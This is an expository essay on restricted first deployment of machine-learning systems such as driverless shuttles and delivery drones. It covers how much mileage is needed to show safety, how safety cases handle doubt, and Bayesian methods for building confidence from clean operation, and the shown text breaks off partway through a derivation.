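# Restricted first deployment of machine-learning systems: gathering evidence early and judging a temporary rise in risk

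## Why a new system may have to start before its safety is proven

Restricted deployment means putting a new system into real use under temporary limits on where it runs, how much work it handles or which tasks it does. A taxi company might run its first driverless cars in one district, by day, at low speed. A hospital might let a new diagnostic program read one kind of scan while a radiologist still reads every image. The limits reduce the harm the system can do while its makers learn how it behaves, and the makers loosen them as evidence comes in.

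Engineers normally want to show that a system is safe before the public encounters it. They often can't do this with machine-learning software, whose behaviour comes from training on examples and not from rules that a programmer wrote. Part of the reason is arithmetic that applies to any system whose failures are rare, and the rest comes from the technology itself.

### The arithmetic of rare harm

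Fatal car crashes are the standard example. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and in 2013 crashes on their roads killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. This death rate is the baseline, meaning the mishap rate of whatever the new system replaces. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without killing anyone to show that their death rate is no higher than the baseline.

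Suppose a car has a probability F of a fatal failure in any one mile. The chance that it drives n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. If F were as high as the human rate, a long clean run would be a surprise, and a longer run a bigger one. Kalra and Paddock want a run so long that a car at the human rate would manage it only one time in twenty, which is what 95% confidence amounts to here. Setting (1 − F)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

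n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F

and with F at 1.09 in 100 million, n comes to 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years. The target has hardly moved since: NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator, puts the latest rate at 1.10, which makes it 272 million.

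The same formula gives very different distances for milder mishaps.

| Mishap | Human rate per 100 million miles | Clean miles for 50% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 64 million | 275 million | 422 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 0.9 million | 3.9 million | 6.0 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 0.4 million | 1.6 million | 2.4 million |

So a developer can test for injuries and crashes, but testing for deaths is impractical. The requirement of 275 million miles is the lowest possible, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. A single death raises it to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring the fatality rate to within 20%, rather than only putting an upper bound on it, would require observing 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars about 400 years.

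The test would also reject many good cars. A car exactly as safe as the average driver would kill three people on average over 275 million miles, so it would nearly always fail. A car ten times safer would still fail about a quarter of the time.

Short tests have the opposite fault, because nearly any system passes them. In the talk *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, Strigini, a reliability researcher at City, University of London, imagines a car that has driven a million miles without a death and asks how anyone would know whether it kills once in 100 million miles or once in 10 million. Nobody could tell from that record, because even a car with the worse rate gets through its first million miles without a death nine times in ten. Google's fleet was in about this position when Kalra and Paddock wrote. It had driven 1.3 million autonomous miles and had 11 crashes,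 two of which caused injuries.

*CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the reliability of machine-learned components, still treats proving safety by mileage as impractical for rare catastrophes. Waymo (2026) reported 270 million autonomous miles in September, close to the 275 million needed for such a proof, but that target counts only miles without a death. Waymo also built up its total while already carrying passengers on public roads, so those miles could not have been a condition for deployment.

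Strigini concludes that an assessor has to use whatever else is known before the driving starts, which for conventional software is a great deal.

### What machine learning takes away

Designers of the most critical control systems routinely claim less than one failure in a billion demands, although no one tests a billion demands. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that engineers justify such claims by understanding the system almost completely. They know how the design works, list its hazards, and can show how the design removes or contains each one. Testing supports this argument but doesn't have to prove the claim on its own.

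Testing cannot reveal rare harms, so engineers also rely on understanding how a system works. With a trained neural network, they have little such understanding. Its behaviour comes from training on a large but limited set of examples, and its inner workings do not show an engineer why it will brake for one pedestrian and might miss another. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) describes training data as taking the place of a written specification, one that is always incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of camera image and laser scan. Mathematical proof methods exist for a few narrow properties but do not scale to large networks, so engineers fall back on testing, even though it misses rare harms.

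Tests of machine-learning systems are also less informative, because a good score in one setting may be a poor guide to performance in another. The National Academies describe an image classifier that told bears from dogs largely by the snow behind the bears. They also describe a common failure in medicine, in which a program trained on a university hospital's patients makes more mistakes among military veterans or in a rural clinic, where cases that were rare in training are ordinary. Some hazards appear only once a system is in real use.

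To avoid part of this problem, Bloomfield and Rushby favour putting a simple, conventionally engineered guard around the network and proving properties of the guard. The guard intervenes whenever the system strays outside safe bounds. Where a guard can be simple, this works and reduces the need to learn from live operation. On a road, however, the guard needs the positions of other vehicles, and finding them generally takes machine learning again. Strigini accepts that a simple monitor may miss nothing, but thinks this is less likely in more complicated surroundings. For driving, then, guards narrow but don't close the gap between what one can show beforehand and what one would like to show.

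Testimony from RAND (2018) urged regulators to increase the use and exposure of autonomous vehicles gradually, as the vehicles met increasingly strict safety criteria. Exposure is the amount of operation in which a mishap could happen, measured in miles, hours, trips or cases. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise accept some "learning by doing" for new technologies where society can tolerate some failures. They do not think it transfers directly to systems too important to fail, where the harm would be irreversible or would fall on society at large. This exclusion seems right, because learning from mishaps requires being able to tolerate at least one.

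### The safety case and its defeaters

Someone still has to decide that a small start is safe enough. That decision usually rests on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the London consultancy Adelard, wrote a set of templates for such cases for the British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. In their scheme, a claim is an assertion about a property of the system, evidence is the factual material that supports it, and an argument links the two. A claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague for evidence to support directly, so whoever writes the case splits it into smaller claims until a test or document can support each one.

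In an invented example, one of the smaller claims about a driverless shuttle on a hospital campus is that it stops for people on the campus crossings. The evidence is that it stopped every time in 3,000 staged crossings. The argument linking this evidence to the claim is that the staged crossings resemble real ones. If they do, the arithmetic above gives 95% confidence that the shuttle fails to stop for fewer than one person in a thousand.

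The reviewers look for defeaters, stated reasons to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as an engineer's log from another day that shows the shuttle driving past a man with an umbrella without stopping. An undercutting defeater removes the grounds for believing the claim without showing that it is false. If all 3,000 trials took place in dry weather, for example, the team has no grounds for thinking the shuttle copes with rain. The team can run more trials in the wet, or it can limit the claim to dry days and park the shuttle when it rains, which narrows the operating domain, the set of conditions in which the system may work. It can also accept the doubt and write down why, or start the shuttle at one quiet crossing, with an attendant aboard, and see what happens when it rains.

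### An answer without a method

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that last course again and again. They had collected defeaters at two expert workshops in 2020, with a transport vehicle on well-managed ground and a surveillance drone in mind, and they set possible answers beside each. "Deploy in limited capacity to gain confidence" is among the answers when

- no established standards apply to the system;
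- nobody can find practicable design controls for the machine learning;
- nobody can find practicable controls for a human operator to apply.

They give the same advice in their template for modified systems, for cases where there is little best practice to follow, where controls on a changed network are lacking, or where a change is too complex to specify. They also suggest gaining experience through "limited initial deployment" when the likelihood of a machine-learning failure is hard to quantify.

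Limited deployment is an odd answer to a defeater because, unlike completing more trials in the rain, it doesn't remove the doubt before the system starts operating. It is a plan for removing the doubt later, while limiting the harm that can follow if the doubt turns out to be justified. For two of the defeaters, the missing design controls and the missing operator controls, Bloomfield and colleagues also advise considering not deploying at all if no one can show that the risk is tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", the British legal standard for reducing risk. Those entries give an assessor no basis for choosing between limited deployment and no deployment.

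For a novel system, according to the templates, it might be appropriate to assess whether early operation with limitations could raise confidence significantly, and whether "this period of increased risk was acceptable". The templates also state that the criteria for judging risk may have to allow for "temporary increases in risk but a longer-term benefit", though the same discussion includes a warning that a limited first deployment may call for less tolerance of risk than usual. On how to do the assessment, they state only that it would probably need some quantitative modelling, and they cite three earlier papers. They give no formula, threshold or worked case. They leave open how to judge whether the temporary increase in risk is acceptable, and the rest of the case for restricted deployment depends on that judgement.

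Later work has supplied part of a method. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), Bishop and colleagues formalised "confidence bootstrapping", in which each stage of a deployment depends on a lower bound on the probability that the system will operate without failure for a further limited stretch. The bound comes from conservative Bayesian inference, which starts with the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with the few things an assessor can justify, then updates them on evidence. An operator can use the bound to decide how confident to be about the next stretch. Whether the people on the road should have to bear the remaining risk is a separate judgement, which depends on what "increased" means.

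### Three meanings of higher risk

Bloomfield and colleagues do not say what the risk increases from. There are at least three possibilities, and they call for different decisions.

The risk during early deployment may be above the target for the mature system. Opinions on the right target differ widely, and Strigini mentions proposals ranging from "as good as the average driver" to 10 or even 100 times better. If a regulator wants cars ten times better than the average driver and the first ones are only twice as good, they miss the target by a factor of five, but each mile they take over from a human driver is still safer on average. It is hard to justify waiting while human drivers cause more injuries, unless the gains and losses fall on different people, such as passengers and cyclists.

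The risk may also be above the baseline because the system is known to perform worse. Kalra and Paddock point out that autonomous vehicles might perform worse than human drivers in some cases because of bad weather or complex surroundings. An operator who knows this and still deploys them in such conditions can forecast the extra injuries. More driving won't remove this added risk, because it doesn't come from uncertainty about the system. Only improving the system will, and the people who benefit may not be the ones who were injured. Often the sensible response is to exclude those conditions from the operating domain.

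A system can also have a higher expected risk than the baseline even though it is probably safer. Say an assessor gives a new car a 90% chance of causing injuries at half the human rate and a 10% chance of causing them at ten times that rate. The average is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.45, so on its first mile the car carries 45% more risk than a human driver. The excess comes from the 10% chance that the car is much more dangerous. Human drivers cause 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so over a million miles the expected excess is about a third of an injury.

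A car known to have 1.45 times the human injury rate would cause the same expected excess of injuries as the doubtful car if both drove the full million miles. But the doubtful car can be stopped early if it turns out to be bad. A bad car will injure about eight people in a million miles, compared with none or one for a good car, so an operator who counts injuries will notice well before the end. Restricted operation is useful in this case because it settles the doubt while the limits keep the harm small.

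A restricted deployment provides useful evidence only about mishaps frequent enough to count. A million miles of driving will probably pass without a death even in an unsafe car, so the operator will have learned almost nothing about the risk of death. Injuries or near misses can stand in for deaths if their rates rise and fall together, but the safety case must then include that claim, which will have its own defeaters.

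## How limits on place, load and task change the risk

A safety case for restricted deployment makes claims about the limits as well as about the system. Bloomfield and colleagues split their top claim by time: the system must meet its safety requirements when it starts work, and it must go on meeting them afterwards. Before each stage of a restricted deployment, the case has to support five claims:

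- The limits are definite. Two people reading the description would agree on whether a given street, hour or task falls inside it.
- Equipment or staff enforce the limits while the system is running.
- The risk inside the limits is acceptable for as long as the restricted period lasts.
- The evidence could change the decision. Some results would lead the operator to stop, and others to widen the service.
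- The operator can withdraw the system quickly without causing new harm.

The claims about evidence and withdrawal are easy to neglect. If a company will expand after a year regardless of what it records, the records can't affect that decision. A town that sells its buses when driverless shuttles arrive can't withdraw the shuttles without stranding people, so the safety case should include keeping the old service available.

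Different organisations may have to support different claims. The British Department for Transport commissioned HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a framework for low-speed vehicles. Under this framework, the manufacturer submits a safety case for the vehicle and the operator submits another for the deployment. The operator's case covers the hazards of the specific route and how the operator's workshop will keep the vehicles to the manufacturer's specification.

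### Expected harm as a sum

To judge the risk inside the limits, an assessor can divide the planned operation into conditions, such as motorways at night or residential streets by day, and add up the harm expected in each:

expected harm = Σ (exposure × mishap rate × severity)

Exposure here is the distance driven in that condition, the mishap rate is the number of mishaps per kilometre, and severity is the average harm per mishap. The total is the collective risk, weighted by severity.

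Each kind of limit reduces a different part of the total risk. A limit on place, weather or hours removes whole conditions from the total. If the fleet never uses motorways, motorway driving adds nothing to the risk, however badly the vehicles would have driven there. A limit on load, such as a cap on the number of vehicles, reduces exposure in the conditions that remain. Limits on task, speed or payload mostly reduce severity. A moving vehicle's energy grows with the square of its speed, so a shuttle at 25 km/h hits with a quarter of the energy it would have at 50 km/h.

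The division isn't exact. A slower vehicle also stops sooner, which lowers its mishap rate, although on a fast road other drivers may hit it from behind.

Deleting a condition from the sum doesn't delete the journeys. Somebody still makes them, usually in a car with a human driver, and some of those people get hurt. To see what the new system adds, the assessor has to subtract the baseline in every condition:

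excess harm = Σ (exposure × (mishap rate − baseline rate) × severity)

### A fleet on all roads and a few shuttles

The numbers in this example are invented. A company could put a large fleet on all roads at once or start with twenty shuttles on slow routes in daytime. The mishap is an injury, and all injuries count equally, so severity does not affect the comparison.

| | Fleet on all roads | Twenty shuttles |
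|---|---|---|
| Distance in a year | 50 million km | 1 million km |
| Injuries per million km | 1 | 0.4 |
| Baseline for the same roads and hours | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Expected injuries in a year | 50 | 0.4 |
| Expected with human drivers | 10 | 0.1 |
| Excess injuries | 40 | 0.3 |
| Rate compared with its own baseline | 5 times | 4 times |

The restrictions cut the excess from 40 injuries a year to 0.3, a factor of about 133. Most of this reduction comes from driving less. The distance falls by a factor of 50, while the excess per kilometre falls by a factor of less than three. On its gentle routes the technology is still four times as dangerous as the drivers it replaces, only slightly less than the five times it would be if deployed everywhere.

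Comparing the shuttles with the all-roads baseline of 0.2 would hide this, because their rate of 0.4 would look only twice as high. Had their rate been 0.15, they would have seemed 25% safer than human drivers but been 50% more dangerous than human drivers on the same streets at the same hours, because slow streets in daylight are easy for human drivers too. Whoever restricts the system must therefore restrict the baseline in the same way. This can be hard, because injury statistics for three particular streets between nine and five may be sparse or may not exist.

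An expected 0.3 extra injuries a year is a small number, but it is a total for everyone on the route and doesn't show how much of the risk falls on one person who crosses there every day. Whether it is acceptable also depends on what the company learns from the deployment. If the shuttles' true rate is 0.4 injuries a year, they have about a two-in-three chance of injuring no one in a year, compared with nine in ten for human drivers covering the same distance. A year without injuries is therefore only weak evidence that the shuttles are as safe as human drivers, because restricting the shuttles to limit harm also leaves fewer injuries to learn from.

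The claim that evidence could change the decision must then rest on events more frequent than injuries. HORIBA MIRA recommends recording failures that did no harm. If a vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian who then stays on the pavement, the operator should log a near miss, because the failure could have led to an injury. Such failures appear much sooner than collisions, since fewer things have to go wrong at once.

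### The domain on paper and on the street

The sum depends on a list of conditions taken from the operating domain. Engineers use this term for several things, which HORIBA MIRA separates. The designed domain is the set of conditions the manufacturer built the vehicle for. The target domain is where the operator plans to run it, down to the actual streets. The current domain is the set of conditions around the vehicle at a given moment, which can lie outside both of the others.

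HORIBA MIRA insists on actual streets because some hazards, such as a hidden car park exit, exist in only one place. It also recommends doing a significant part of the whole-vehicle testing on the deployment route. Under its scheme, a regulator could not approve a vehicle for Milton Keynes based on tests in Greenwich and Coventry, because roads vary too much for one licence to cover them all.

Choosing the right level of detail is harder. In *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, Osborne and Hawkins warn against trying to catalogue every object a machine might meet, with its size, colour and texture. They start with broad groups, such as moving and fixed objects, and add detail only where the safety analysis shows that it matters. In one of their examples, moisture could be dangerous because it lies on the ground or because it obscures a camera lens,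 and an engineer can't tell which matters before choosing the tyres and the camera.

Osborne and Hawkins also argue that a domain means little without a statement of what the system can do and what it will have to do. They imagine a shuttle between an airport terminal and its car parks whose forward laser scanner fails. The danger depends on the weather and on whether the shuttle has to pass through junctions or pedestrian crossings.

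An operator who plans to widen the domain later has another reason to describe it carefully. *ODD Change Management*, from the German software-engineering institute Fraunhofer IESE, recommends linking each piece of safety analysis to the features of the environment it depends on. If a primary school then opens beside the route, the team can find every claim that assumed few children nearby and redo only those parts of the analysis.

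### Keeping the system inside its limits

A geofence is a boundary set in software. The system compares its measured position with a map, and its planner rejects any path that crosses the boundary. Geofences restrict only place, so designers add runtime monitors to check other conditions while the system is working. Bloomfield and colleagues organise their monitor as three guards, for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour, with recovery actions for when a guard finds a problem.

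How a system responds to leaving its domain matters as much as detecting that it has left. Osborne and Hawkins think it inevitable that an autonomous system will sometimes find itself outside its domain, because weather changes and parts fail. If continuing would be immediately unsafe, the system may have to hand over to a person or carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over and stopping. In milder cases it can continue in a reduced domain with extra restrictions. HORIBA MIRA lists the equipment that must be free of faults for each reduced mode, so a shuttle that has lost one sensor might still finish its trip at walking pace.

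Stopping can also create a hazard, for example when a shuttle halts on a level crossing or in front of an ambulance. The safety case needs to account for that risk.

Short spells outside the domain can add substantially to the risk. Suppose the twenty shuttles drive 1% of their distance in sudden heavy rain, which they weren't designed for, and that their injury rate there is fifty times higher, at 20 per million km. Those 10,000 km add 0.2 injuries a year, about half the total for the whole service in good conditions. An assessor who assumes the shuttles always stay within their written limits will leave out these injuries.

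Aviation regulators have had to write enforcement into their rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022) for Amazon's MK27-2, a delivery drone weighing up to 89 pounds, cover the loss of the radio link to the pilot. If that happens, the drone must immediately and automatically take an action its makers chose in advance: follow a safe route, circle, land or end the flight. The drone's design must also prevent take-off when the link is already too weak, or its flight manual must prohibit it.

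Amazon can't rely only on a ban in the manual to keep the drone out of rain, snow or ice that it can't handle. Amazon must also either set further limits that keep the drone from entering such weather by accident, or provide a way to detect the weather and show that the drone can avoid or leave it. Pairing a limit with a means of keeping to it is useful in any restricted deployment.

### One fault across the whole fleet

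The expected-harm sum gives an average, so it does not show whether mishaps happen one at a time or all at once. Vehicles in a fleet can fail together because they run the same software and often rely on the same satellites.

In a fleet of twenty shuttles, each might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing its position on any given day. If the failures are independent, two or more shuttles will fail on the same day about once in 15 years. If the cause is a fault in a shared signal, all twenty will fail together about once in three years. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, but a control room that copes easily with one stranded shuttle may be unable to handle twenty. This difference is lost if the risk is calculated by adding up failures as though each were equally severe.

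Amazon planned to have one pilot look after as many as 20 drones. The Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, told the FAA it wanted it to be extremely unlikely that several drones would need the pilot at the same moment, and doubted that this was feasible given interference with satellite navigation and unexpected gusts. The FAA replied that its test conditions require Amazon to demonstrate reliability, and safe behaviour after probable failures, with the maximum number of drones per pilot. Testing at full load is sensible, but it reveals a fault shared by several drones only if the testers think to cause one.

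The union also noted that a geofence depends on satellite positioning, as do many contingency plans. When positioning fails, the drone loses both its navigation and its geofence. The union wanted geofencing to be compulsory, but the FAA kept it optional, as one of several ways to contain a drone. The FAA did require a test showing that a probable failure of satellite positioning does not let the drone leave its area.

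HORIBA MIRA similarly recommends that road vehicles remain safe when outside signals are lost or corrupted. For a geofence, corruption is worse than loss because a false position inside the boundary looks the same as a true one. A second source of position that doesn't depend on satellites helps with both problems. Capping the number of vehicles operating at once also helps by limiting how many can fail together.

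### Conditions that people leave out

All these defences assume that the written domain contains the conditions that matter. This assumption is doubtful for machine learning, because people describe the domain in human terms such as road type, weather and time of day. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, point out that a trained network works on arrays of numbers, and that the boundary between what it handles well and badly need not follow any human category. Fog and rain make driving harder for people, but they may not be the conditions that cause a particular image classifier to make errors.

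In their example, YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, labelled a painting on the side of a building as a bus. An operating domain of "urban streets, daytime, dry" would include that wall, and a weather monitor would not flag it. They also cite the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle. The software kept changing its classification of her and lost track of her path each time. Any description of city traffic would include both pedestrians and bicycles.

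Ryan and McDermid conclude that a more detailed human description can make matters worse by creating false confidence. They would probe the trained network to find out where it actually fails, then build monitors and other safeguards for those cases. They say they don't know how feasible this is. Retraining could also change where the network fails.

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, German Aerospace Center, 2026) presents a more developed proposal, which starts from data, for domains whose limits interact. An expert can easily write down a range for an aircraft's speed and a range for visibility, but specifying which speeds are acceptable at which visibility is much harder. A simple table of ranges permits every combination, including fast landings in fog.

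Their method takes recorded conditions that belong to the domain and measures how close a new condition x is to each of them. Each recorded condition i gives a score αᵢ(x), which is 1 for an exact match and falls towards 0 with distance. The overall score is

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − αₙ(x))

so two records that each score 0.5 combine to give 0.75. The new condition counts as inside the domain if α(x) reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, Christensen and colleagues use records they had kept back, and choose how often they are willing to exclude a condition that really belongs. If a condition known to be outside scores too highly, they narrow the reach of the nearby records until it doesn't. A runtime monitor could apply the same test during operation.

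This deals well with untried combinations, such as the fast landing in fog, as long as the records cover the domain adequately. It doesn't deal with the painted bus, because someone still has to decide which quantities to record, and a log of speed, rainfall and light level doesn't capture a misleading mural. For now, a safety case has to include "the domain leaves out something that matters to the model" as a standing defeater. An operator can weaken it by testing on the actual route and logging near misses there, but can't remove it.

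### Test hours for delivery drones

Drone certification shows what happens when a regulator ties the amount of testing to the people at risk. The logic follows from the sum. Say a falling drone endangers an area A on the ground, and there are ρ people in the open per square kilometre. A crash then hits someone with a probability of roughly ρA. If the regulator will tolerate at most h people hit per flying hour, the drone may crash no more than h/(ρA) times an hour. Testers need about three divided by that rate in flying hours without a crash to show this with 95% confidence, just as with the deaths in road traffic:

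test hours ≈ 3ρA / h

The amount of testing required therefore rises in proportion to the number of people under the drones. In an invented example with a danger area of 20 square metres and a tolerance of one person hit per 50,000 flying hours, a town with 2,000 people outdoors per square kilometre requires 6,000 hours of test flights, while farmland with 20 requires 60. Three drones each flying eight hours a day would finish the town test in 250 days and the farmland test in two and a half days.

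By the same calculation, a drone that crashes every 20 hours is acceptable over farmland. As with the shuttles, the limit makes an unreliable machine acceptable by keeping it away from people, and this should be stated openly in the safety case.

The FAA's own scheme is similar but has no published arithmetic. In 2020 the FAA proposed to test Amazon's drone for flight over areas up to a stated population density, and to write that density into the certificate as a limit. The final criteria of 2022 replaced density with the operating environment that the applicant describes, because the FAA had realised that residents per square mile can be a bad measure of how many people are under the drone. A delivery route through a dense city may follow a greenway where few people walk, and an industrial district with almost no residents may be crowded during working hours.

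The FAA still ties the amount of reliability testing to where a drone flies and what it does. For example, a drone doing agricultural work in the countryside needs fewer hours of testing than the same drone delivering parcels in a city. The criteria don't give the number of hours for either use, because the FAA settles the method of compliance with each applicant. When a commenter asked whether the tests were meant to meet a numerical safety target, the FAA answered only that applicants must accumulate the flying hours successfully. Without a target, an outsider can't work out how much risk the hours rule out.

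Throughout the test's required hours, the drone may not crash, go out of control, leave its area or make an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery zone. The flights must include the worst combinations of conditions such as weight, wind and weather. A drone-industry coalition asked the FAA not to restart the count of hours automatically after a single failure if the manufacturer had found and fixed the cause, but the FAA held that no percentage of failures was acceptable.

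Other limits cap how severe the harm can be. *Standard Practice for Development of a Durability and Reliability Flight Demonstration Program* (2020), published by the standards organisation ASTM, applies to electric drones that fly no higher than 400 feet, avoid open-air crowds and carry no more than 25,000 foot-pounds of kinetic energy. Amazon's drone has a little over half that much energy at full weight and maximum cruising speed. ASTM also requires at least three aircraft in the demonstration, so that the result doesn't depend on one good aircraft.

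The FAA (2024) was still setting criteria separately for each drone model when it assessed Wing's Hummingbird. It has since proposed a general rule, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the pilot's sight. *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, lists the limits within which an operator would need only a permit. The proposed rule sorts areas into categories, from category 1 for the emptiest to category 5 for the centres of big cities.

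| Use | Maximum weight | Aircraft active at once | Highest population category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel delivery | 55 lb | 100 | 3 |
| Surveying | 110 lb | 25 | 3 |
| Demonstration flights | 110 lb | 50 | 2 |
| Farming | 1,320 lb | 10 | 1 |

The columns for weight, fleet size and population correspond to severity, exposure and place in the sum. The bottom row shows the trade between them. At the same speed, the heaviest farm drone carries 24 times the energy of the heaviest delivery drone, but the proposal confines it to places where it is least likely to hit anyone. To exceed the permit limits, a delivery or farming company would need a certificate, for which the FAA would require a safety management system, an approved training programme and closer oversight. The permit limits don't expire, so a permit alone is not a restricted deployment, but a company could use one as the first stage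 of a deployment and apply for a certificate later.

According to DLA Piper, Part 108 would also let manufacturers declare that their drones meet industry standards accepted by the FAA, instead of having each type certified in the traditional way. The rule would bring back population density as a limit. Whether the trouble with greenways and industrial districts returns will depend on how finely the density categories divide the map and what time of day people are counted.

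The rule is not yet in force. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Matt Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the final version had been under federal review since 10 July, with a legal deadline of 7 December. One disputed provision would require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones in some airspace, which would place part of the burden of avoiding collisions on other pilots. The pilots' union had already told the FAA, in its comments on Amazon's drone, that crews can't easily see most drones.

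## How much confidence operation without mishaps gives

Suppose the twenty shuttles drive their first million kilometres and injure nobody. An assessor who ignores everything except this record can still put an upper limit on their injury rate, by running Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic backwards, from distance to rate. If injuries happen independently and at a steady rate λ, the chance of covering an exposure T without one is e^(−λT). This chance falls to 5% when λT is about 3, so the assessor can claim, with 95% confidence, that

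λ < 3 / T

The shuttles drive 1 million km a year, so T is 1 million km, and a year without injuries puts their injury rate below 3 per million km. The human baseline is 0.1 per million km, so the shuttles could still be up to thirty times as dangerous. Lowering the bound to the baseline would take 30 million km without an injury, which this fleet would need thirty years to drive.

The 95% is also easy to misread as the chance that the shuttles are below the bound. That chance depends partly on how likely they were to be above it in the first place. Zhao, Salako and colleagues explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) that people base decisions on either measure, although the two have radically different meanings.

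### Evidence and harm grow together

The product λT in the formula is also the expected number of mishaps during the exposure T. A clean run long enough to reject a rate with 95% confidence is therefore long enough for a system with that rate to cause three mishaps on average. If the operator learns only by counting mishaps, halving the exposure halves the harm a bad system would be expected to do, but doubles the lowest rate that a clean run can rule out.

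A speed limit, by contrast, lets the operator learn from slow collisions, which do less damage. The operator then has to argue that these collisions are a fair guide to the injuries that matter.

A larger fleet gathers evidence sooner, but each mile is just as dangerous. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks, while a hundred cars would need more than twelve years. If the cars kill at ten times the human rate, the first death comes on average after about 9 million miles with either fleet. The hundred cars take five months to drive that far, and the 10,000 take a day and a half. If the company then needs a week to decide to stop, the small fleet will probably kill nobody else, while the large one will kill four or five more people. A small fleet therefore gives people time to react, which the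 formula leaves out.

### When a short period still teaches much

How much a year without mishaps should raise an assessor's confidence depends on what the assessor thought possible beforehand, although the bound of 3 per million km makes such a year look nearly worthless as evidence. In the earlier example, the shuttles had an expected rate of 0.4 injuries per million km, and two assessors could both expect that rate for different reasons.

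One of them is sure that the rate is 0.4 injuries a year, perhaps because the shuttles have a well-understood weakness. A year without injuries, which has a 67% chance of happening, doesn't change that estimate, so the assessor still expects 0.4 injuries the next year.

The other thinks there is a 90% chance that the shuttles are good, with a rate of 0.05, and a 10% chance that they are bad, with a rate of 3.55. The average is again 0.4. After a clean year this assessor multiplies each probability by the chance that such shuttles would have had a clean year:

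- good: 0.9 × e^(−0.05) = 0.856
- bad: 0.1 × e^(−3.55) = 0.003

The chance that the shuttles are bad is now 0.003 out of 0.859, or about 0.3%. Their expected rate has fallen from 0.4, four times the baseline, to about 0.06, below the baseline. Both assessors accepted the same expected harm at the start of the year, but only the second can now expect a lower rate.

This result depends a good deal on the rate of 3.55. Shuttles that bad would probably have injured three or four people in the year, so a year without injuries nearly rules them out. The next table keeps the initial 10% chance that the shuttles are bad but varies the injury rate of bad shuttles. The last column multiplies that rate by the chance that the shuttles are bad after a year without injuries.

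| Injuries per million km if bad | Chance of a clean year if bad | Chance they are bad after a clean year | Expected injuries per million km from this suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 6.6% | 0.033 |
| 1 | 37% | 4.1% | 0.041 |
| 2 | 14% | 1.6% | 0.031 |
| 3.55 | 3% | 0.3% | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.0005% | under 0.001 |

After a run without mishaps, the possible mishap rate that leaves the most risk is near 1/T, or about one mishap in the exposure so far, T. Shuttles with a much higher rate would have hurt someone already, and those with a much lower rate do little harm. A system with a rate of 1/T completes the run without a mishap more than a third of the time. After two clean years, the most worrying rate would be half what it was after one.

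### The trouble with choosing a prior

An assessor has to obtain the figures 90%, 0.05 and 3.55 somehow. The textbook way to update on evidence requires a complete prior, which gives a probability to every possible mishap rate. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, doubt that experts can supply one. People judge probabilities well when they forecast often and soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. But an expert in critical software sees few products and hardly ever learns the true failure rate of a good one.

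Strigini and Povyakalo show that confidence grows far too fast if we claim ignorance and treat every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This prior looks very cautious because it implies that the system fails half the time on average. But most of its weight lies on systems so bad that a handful of successes rules them out.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, considered software that acts on demand, such as an emergency shutdown system. They calculated how many demands it must handle without failure before an assessor can be 99% sure that it will also handle the next 46 without failure. With the flat prior, the answer is 4,602. They then kept only three facts from that prior: the probabilities it gives to failure rates below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000,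 and above one in 10,000. Within each range, they assumed the least favourable distribution of that probability. The answer rose to 46,861. The flat prior had required only about a tenth as many demands because of details of its shape that nobody had reason to believe.

Their calculation uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor considers all the priors that fit the justified facts and uses the one that gives the worst answer.

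### Deriving the confidence horizon

The simplest version, in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022), needs only one number from the assessor. This is P, the prior confidence that the system has no design fault capable of causing a mishap. A system without such a fault has zero probability of a mishap, however long it runs, because the analysis excludes mishaps with other causes, such as burst tyres and reckless drivers in other cars. With probability 1 − P the system has a fault, and the assessor claims to know nothing about how often that fault causes mishaps.

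The system has completed some amount of operation without a mishap, and the operator wants to run it for a further k times that amount. If s is the chance that a faulty system would have completed the past operation without a mishap, the chance that it would complete both the past and the future operation without one is s^(1+k).

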